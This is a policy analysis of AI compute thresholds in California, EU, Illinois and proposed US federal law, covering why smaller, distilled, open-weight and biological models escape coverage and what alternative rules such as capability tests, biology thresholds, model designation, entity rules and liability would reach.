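Months before a model exists, its developer knows roughly how many parameters and tokens it plans to use, and can estimate the training compute from them. The developer then has time to hire safety staff, budget for an audit and secure its computers before there is a model to steal. Testing the model's abilities would be a more direct way to judge the danger, but this requires at least a partly trained model, and two competent teams can reach different conclusions about the same one.

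Calculating compute also costs almost nothing. A start-up planning a training run of 10^23 FLOP can tell in a minute, without a lawyer, that the law doesn't cover it, because the threshold is 1,000 times higher. A law that applied to any model with "dangerous capabilities" might force thousands of small companies to pay for tests to prove they were exempt.

Outsiders can check a claim about compute reasonably well because large training runs need a lot of chips and electricity. SB 1047 would have used this by requiring operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough capacity to train a covered model. The bill defined a cluster partly by a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At full capacity, a cluster of that size could perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days.

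The other size tests do worse on California's criteria. Revenue is simple, and public companies have to report it, but a fast-growing developer may not know in January whether it will pass $500 million by December. Computing cost depends on market prices, and SB 1047 would have let developers reasonably assess the cost themselves. AI spending is the hardest to check, because someone has to decide which salaries, chips and buildings to include. Lawmakers who want to spare small companies have to accept some of these problems, because compute alone does not show whether a developer can afford to comply.

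A developer planning a training run of 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP could fall below the 10^26 compute threshold by using 3% less data, which would hardly affect the model. A company that already has several models above the threshold has little incentive to do this, but a developer training its first such model could have a strong one.

Officials also need to find out when a developer crosses the threshold. The EU requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass 10^25 FLOP. From January 2027, Illinois will require large developers to file a disclosure statement, although this won't cover a laboratory with no revenue. California has no register of frontier developers. If a company there trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and used it only internally, it would not have to publish a transparency report, and state officials might not know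 that the law applied to it.

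## How smaller models fall outside, and what could cover them

A terrorist could kill 1,000 people, about 20 times SB 53's harm threshold, using a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, 10% below the US coverage threshold. SB 53 would not require the developer to have a safety plan or even to report the attack, unless it had also trained a model above the coverage threshold. New York and Illinois law would give the same result. So would the FRONTIER Act, which would impose no duties on companies without a frontier model, as Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, notes with approval.

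The gap also includes large companies' smaller models. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by reference to frontier models, so a large developer's safety plan can leave out its smaller ones. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, whose weights anyone can download. Epoch AI puts its training compute at 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP, about a twentieth of SB 53's threshold for frontier models.

California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose a significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need another law.

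### Newsom's warning

In Newsom (2024), *SB 1047 Veto Message*, the governor argued that the key question was whether to regulate models by their cost and computation or by their actual risks. He warned that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill covered. He also thought the bill covered too much, because it would have held a large model to strict standards even for basic tasks. It ignored whether a system made critical decisions, handled sensitive data or operated in a high-risk setting.

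A gap in a bill is usually a reason to widen the bill rather than veto it. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued that rules had to apply to the models, because rules about how people use AI would be unenforceable once developers had built unsafe systems. Newsom's best defense of the veto is probably that a partial law can make people feel safer than they are.

Newsom gave no example of a dangerous small model, and in 2024 it would have been hard to find a good one. There is more evidence now, and it supports him more strongly on specialised models than on small general-purpose ones, which mostly catch up with larger models after a delay.

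### How far small general-purpose models lag

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one capability score. Its estimates show how loosely that score depends on training compute:

| Model | Released | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 147 |
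| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 141 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Only Grok 4 is above the US threshold. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored about the same as Grok 4 six months later with roughly 1/86 of the compute, which puts it below even the EU's threshold. GPT-5 was one of the most capable models in the world when OpenAI released it, yet by this estimate it was not a frontier model under SB 53.

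These comparisons are rough because Epoch AI labels its compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative, and the scores have wide margins of error. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) also suggests that Grok 4 was inefficient for its size, which makes Kimi K2.5 look better by comparison. Still, Grok 4 would fall to the US threshold only if its compute estimate were five times too high.

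*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) finds that open-weight models, which anyone can download, have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The true lag is probably longer. Edwards and Emberson note that closed laboratories keep some of their best models private, and *How far behind are open models?* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private tests that developers can't train for. With that correction, the four-month lag would be nearly eight months.

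An open-weight model could exceed the compute threshold. Moonshot released a larger model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that early assessments put it level with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 but behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It has about 65 billion active parameters, according to *On Kimi K3, its capabilities and related discontents*. By the formula in the previous section, Moonshot would have needed to train it on 256 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP, about 17 times as many as in the 400-billion-parameter example. That seems unlikely. Compute used for reinforcement learning also counts toward the threshold, but K3 may well be a near-frontier model that falls outside the US laws.

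US export controls limited Chinese companies' access to advanced chips. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that Yutong Zhang, Moonshot's president, said this had forced the company to focus on research and efficiency. A developer that can't get many chips has a strong reason to learn to build capable models below a compute threshold, even if it doesn't know about SB 53.

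Much smaller models take longer to match the best models. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models running on a single gaming chip that costs under $2,500 matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. Developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, so the delay may be longer in real use.

### Cheaper answers and longer thinking

The cost of using a given level of capability is also falling quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) looked for the cheapest model that could reach a given score on each of five tests in mathematics, science and games of skill. They found that the price of reaching a fixed score fell 13-fold a year. The price of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science exam fell 725-fold in less than 18 months. The decline is fastest when a capability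 is new and slows to about 4.7-fold a year two years later.

This figure measures the price of running models, not the compute needed to train them, so it doesn't show how quickly developers become able to train a given capability with less than 10^26 FLOP. The price also falls much more slowly by other measures. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that quality-adjusted posted prices roughly halved each year, and that the price per completed task stopped falling because newer models produce many more tokens before they answer.

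For misuse, the relevant price is usually the lowest price of a fixed capability, since criminals do not have to buy the best model. But an attack is a long task with many steps, so Zhu's price per task is a reason not to assume that attacks also become 13 times cheaper every year.

Extra tokens also let a model work on a problem for longer or make many attempts, so it can often solve problems that it would otherwise fail. The US coverage thresholds do not count the computing power used to run a model. Two people could use the same small model, one with a laptop and the other with 1,000 chips, and get quite different capabilities from it. Barnett (2026) points out a partial safeguard in *The Closing Window*, which is that if dangerous results need a lot of this computing power, only people with access to large clusters will get them. But the law would have to provide for monitoring those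 clusters, and neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act does.

### Borrowing capability from larger models

Distillation means training a model on a powerful model's answers, which lets a small developer benefit from a larger developer's spending. SB 53 counts the compute used for distillation but not the compute used to train the powerful model.

*Keeping up with the GPTs* describes what happened when DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller ones. On a test of graduate-level science, with four choices per question, the scores fell with size:

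| Model | Active parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 71.5% |
| Distilled model | 32 billion | 62.1% |
| Distilled model | 14 billion | 59.1% |
| Distilled model | 7 billion | 49.1% |
| Distilled model | 1.5 billion | 33.8% |

The smallest model scored only moderately above the 25% expected from guessing. Epoch AI thinks distillation probably reduces the compute needed for broad capability several-fold, but not tenfold, and that a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher is unlikely to keep the same range of abilities. But the savings can be much larger for a narrow skill, and a person planning one kind of attack may need only one skill.

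Distillation also takes little data. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on that many tokens takes less than 10^21 FLOP, or about 1/130,000 of the US threshold.

### Small models in security and biology tests

Researchers have to test particular skills to find out whether a model is dangerous, because general benchmark scores don't show this. They have run such tests on models trained with far less than 10^26 FLOP.

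In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), Wei, Stroebl and colleagues tested how much an attacker could improve an open 32-billion-parameter model at hacking exercises in which it has to find a hidden piece of text. Using methods such as repeated attempts and extra training, they improved its performance by more than 40% relative to its starting point with eight hours on one H100 chip, which costs about $16 at $2 an hour. This is evidence that a test of the original model can underestimate what people will do with it, but it is weak evidence about attacks on a well-defended company because the exercises were designed for students.

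OpenAI tried something similar before releasing gpt-oss-120b, training the model to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking to imitate what an attacker might do with the weights. Even then, it performed worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level in both fields. One of the best open models below the threshold therefore did not seem to bring a new danger in August 2025, but open models have improved a lot since.

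Biology provides better support for Newsom's argument. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in February 2025, was trained on DNA instead of ordinary text. It has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, using about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or 2.2% of the US threshold. Later that year, scientists used models from the Evo family to design complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. They tested about 300 designs in the laboratory, and 16 worked. Skilled biologists did the work, and the viruses are harmless to people, but no general-purpose model had done this before.

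Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. No AI safety law required this precaution. Because the model's weights are public, the precaution also depends on later users not undoing it.

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 AI tools for biology in their *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025). They put 13 in the category of greatest concern, and eight of those were fully open. SB 53 applies only to general-purpose models, so it would probably not cover such tools, however much compute their developers used.

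### How long a fixed threshold lasts

As training becomes more efficient, a fixed compute threshold excludes more capable models every year. If a frontier model takes C FLOP today, the threshold is T, and the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of r each year, the number of years until a model that capable falls to the threshold is:

t = log(C / T) / log(r)

Suppose a frontier model today takes 10^27 FLOP to train, ten times the US threshold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold each year (r = 10). At that rate, developers could match the model with 10^26 FLOP, the threshold amount, after one year. If the model took 5 × 10^27 FLOP instead, they could match it with that amount after 1.7 years.

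Estimates of the rate vary widely. Epoch AI gives an 80% probability that it is between 2 and 50. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds about 1.6 when the amount of data and model size are held fixed. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects several estimates of around 3 or 4. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that favours strict limits on AI development, estimates 60 for developers catching up with an existing capability.

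| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until a 10^27 model's capability reaches 10^26 FLOP | Time until it reaches the EU's 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold (Gundlach) | 4.9 years | 9.8 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI's best guess) | 1 year | 2 years |
| 60-fold (MIRI) | 7 months | 13 months |

Legislators would have several years to revise the threshold under the slowest estimate, but less time than a typical bill takes to pass under the fastest.

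The data behind these rates are poor. Researchers usually pick a level of capability, find models that reach it with less and less compute, and draw a line through what are often only a few points. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that careless use of this method could produce an apparent gain of 5^12, or about 244 million times, in one year.

Small developers may also benefit less from progress than the average figure suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that much of the measured gain came from a few innovations that work better at larger scale. In one comparison that Epoch AI describes, switching to a modern design made training 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern continues, models below the threshold will gain less than those above it, and the threshold will stay useful for longer.

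Other omissions make the calculation too optimistic. It doesn't count the extra computing a model can use when people run it, and the estimates of r don't fully capture recent improvements in reinforcement learning. It also uses general capability as a proxy for danger. A developer who needs only one dangerous skill could acquire it sooner than the calculation suggests, though a model with good test scores might still be unreliable in a real attack.

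Barnett, who works at MIRI, argues that a compute threshold works only if models below it remain safe. Governments would therefore have to keep lowering the threshold or restrict research that makes training more efficient. He proposes both as part of an international agreement that would ban the largest training runs. Restricting research would be a drastic way to preserve a disclosure law like SB 53, and Barnett accepts that rules based on liability or company reporting don't need such close control.

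### The debate over compute thresholds

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, made the best-known case against these thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. For example, she noted that Llama 3 8B outperformed the much larger Falcon 180B, released the year before. Llama 3 8B took about a fifth as much training compute, by the standard formula. She also criticised governments for choosing thresholds that almost no existing model had reached, because nobody could yet have evidence that danger began there.

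If governments wanted to use compute, Hooker preferred thresholds that change as new models appear, combined with other measures of risk. In *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025), she also argued that adding training compute was becoming a less reliable way to improve models.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended the thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They regard compute as the best available first filter because it is related to risk, easy to measure and known before training ends. They think passing the threshold should lead officials to look more closely at a model but should not, by itself, determine what precautions the developer has to take. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025), which Heim wrote with Matteo Pistillo, Suzanne Van Arsdale and Christoph Winter, took the same position and also called for regular updates and additional measures.

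The two camps therefore agree that compute alone is a poor measure of danger, but they disagree about how much a first filter based on it misses. Officials can examine a large but harmless model that the filter selects and reduce the developer's duties, but nobody examines a small, dangerous model that it misses. Heim and Koessler's proposal thus deals well with Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 covered harmless uses of large models, but much less well with his warning about small ones.

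Unlike their proposal, SB 53 imposes duties on developers as soon as a model passes 10^26 FLOP, without an official assessment of the model, and gives nobody the power to examine a suspicious model below that level. The EU's system is closer to the proposal because developers can try to persuade the Commission that a model above 10^25 FLOP does not pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can apply the rules for systemic-risk models to smaller ones.

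King supports the FRONTIER Act but accepts part of Hooker's criticism. He argues that it isn't safe to assume progress will always come from bigger training runs, and he wants officials to be able to lower the threshold as well as raise it. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) gives the usual reason for keeping some threshold, which is that compute and development cost correlate with capability and risk. That correlation is enough to justify a first filter, but it is a weaker basis for exempting every smaller model from all duties.

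### Advance warning from large models

Defenders of the thresholds also argue that if dangerous capabilities appear first in the largest models, a law can concentrate on those models and still give everyone else time to prepare. Konstantin Pilz, Heim and Nicholas Brown developed this idea in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). Better efficiency lets more people reach an existing capability, but it also lets the biggest developers reach new ones. The biggest developers should therefore usually discover a dangerous capability before small developers can reproduce it.

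Recent history mostly fits this pattern. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* divides language model progress into three eras, based on larger training runs, reasoning and agents. In each, a leading laboratory moved ahead, and others then worked out what it had done and closed the gap. The newsletter Interconnects similarly describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up".

Anthropic's Mythos model is an example of how the warning can work. In April 2026, the company restricted access to the model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities in major operating systems without human help, according to CSIS. If open models are four to eight months behind, software companies had until sometime between August and December to fix the flaws before people could download a model with similar abilities.

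That is enough time to repair a lot of software, but not to pass most laws. In California, 15 months passed between Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and the date SB 53 took effect. The warning is also useful only if someone outside the company receives it. SB 53 helps by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, but a developer that keeps a model internal can reveal much less.

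The argument that watching large chatbots gives warning of what smaller models will be able to do is weakest for specialised models. DNA models such as Evo 2 did not get their abilities from a larger chatbot, so watching chatbots would have given little warning of what Evo 2 could do. Officials would need to monitor biological models separately.

### What wider coverage would cost

A simple response would be to lower the US threshold to the EU's 10^25 FLOP. This would cover GPT-5, Grok 4 and GPT-4, but miss the other three models in the earlier table of capability scores. Those three, gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, are all between 4 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Covering all six would require a threshold of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and progress in efficiency would soon make that too high as well.

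Lower thresholds would also place duties on developers with much less money. Suppose safety testing and an audit cost $500,000 for each model, and chips cost $2 an hour:

| Training compute | Approximate cost of training | Testing and audit as a share of that cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | $139 million | 0.4% |
| 6 × 10^24 FLOP | $8.3 million | 6% |
| 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP | $3.1 million | 16% |
| 10^23 FLOP | $139,000 | 360% |

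A well-funded company could afford to pay 6% more, but a university team that spends $139,000 on a model could not pay $500,000 to test it, and would probably abandon the project or do it in another country.

Some duties also do not suit open-weight projects. A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch for misuse and block users, but a developer cannot see what people do with weights they have downloaded, or take the model back. Lawmakers could reasonably require tests before such a release, but a duty to monitor every later user would amount to a ban on releasing weights.

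The dispute has become more heated since Kimi K3 appeared. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly asked the US government to restrict open models associated with unauthorised distillation, according to the market research firm IDC (2026). NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and other companies responded with a letter opposing restrictions. Both sides have obvious commercial interests, since closed developers compete with free models and chip companies sell hardware to people who run them.

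### Five ways to cover smaller models

Each of the main alternatives would reach some models that the compute thresholds miss. The table shows how these alternatives would apply to three imaginary models: a university's DNA model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a rich company's open general-purpose model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and a start-up's small distilled chatbot.

| Rule | University's DNA model | Rich company's open model | Start-up's distilled chatbot |
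|---|---|---|---|
| Test of dangerous capabilities | Covered if the test includes biological design | Covered if it scores high enough | Covered if it scores high enough |
| Threshold of 10^23 FLOP for biological data | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| EU-style designation | Probably not covered | Covered if officials act | Covered if officials act |
| Rules for the whole developer | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
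| Liability with no size test | Covered after harm | Covered after harm | Covered after harm, but may be unable to pay |

**Capability tests.** King suggests counting a model as a frontier model if it passes 10^26 FLOP or scores high enough on any one of several benchmarks that show the potential for catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department would choose and update the benchmarks. This is the most direct answer to Newsom because it is based on what a model can do.

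Developers have to train a model before anyone can test it, so the rule could not require security during training. Developers could also avoid a high score by testing their models badly, and later users could improve a model after its test. In Zhu's study of prices, the scores ranked models reliably but did not reliably measure the distances between them. When Zhu removed benchmarks whose questions might have leaked into training data, the ranking hardly changed, but the estimated price trend changed a lot. A law that covered the 20 highest-scoring models might therefore work better than one with a fixed score threshold, although whether it covered a developer would then depend on how well rivals' models scored.

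The government could reduce the burden on small developers by testing their models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already develops testing methods. It could start with models that score well on ordinary benchmarks or are trained on sensitive biological data.

**Lower thresholds for biological data.** President Biden's revoked executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold. Evo 2's training compute was more than 20 times the biological threshold. This rule is easy to apply before training, and it covers the area where small models cause the most concern.

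It would also cover a lot of harmless medical research, and could miss a smaller tool trained on a few especially sensitive datasets. The word "mainly" creates another gap, because a developer could avoid the rule by mixing DNA data with a larger amount of ordinary text. A threshold based on the amount of sensitive data might work better than one based on compute, if biologists could agree on a list of such data. Governments can also add protection outside AI law by requiring companies that make DNA to check their orders and customers, which helps no matter which model produced a design.

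**Designating individual models.** When the European Commission decides whether to designate a smaller model, it can consider the model's abilities, data and number of users as well as its compute. It would not need a new law to designate a model like Kimi K3.

Regulators would have to notice a model before they could designate it, and a small laboratory may not attract attention until something goes wrong. Designation after an open release is often too late, because people already have copies. Regulators can also designate only general-purpose models. Under the Commission's guidelines, such a model normally generates language, images or video, so a model that produces DNA sequences probably isn't covered.

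**Rules for the whole developer.** *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that lawmakers should regulate the largest AI developers as companies instead of focusing on individual models. A company's duties could then cover everything it builds, including a small open model like gpt-oss-120b. The company could not escape these duties by training more efficiently, and small companies would be exempt.

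That last feature is also the main weakness, since a start-up or university would stay exempt whatever its model could do. Choosing the right companies is also difficult. King wants the FRONTIER Act's "very large" tier to include any frontier developer that passes either the revenue test or the spending test, so that a laboratory with no customers could not avoid it. But the imaginary supermarket chain from the previous section would then be included because of its grocery revenue, and would need an assessment from a licensed evaluator every six months. The spending test alone would cover the laboratory and leave out the supermarket.

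A legislature could make every developer liable for harm that its model caused, whatever the model's size. Nobody would need to predict which models were dangerous, and a developer of a harmless model would pay nothing. This could give a rich company a strong incentive to test its small models before releasing them.

Liability is least effective for the developers that the coverage thresholds leave out, because many of them would be judgment-proof. A volunteer project, for example, may have no assets. Victims might also struggle to prove who was responsible if one company trained the original model, another distilled it and a stranger fine-tuned the result. Compulsory insurance would help victims get paid, but insurers would face the same testing problem as a regulator, and open-weight developers often have no income to pay premiums.
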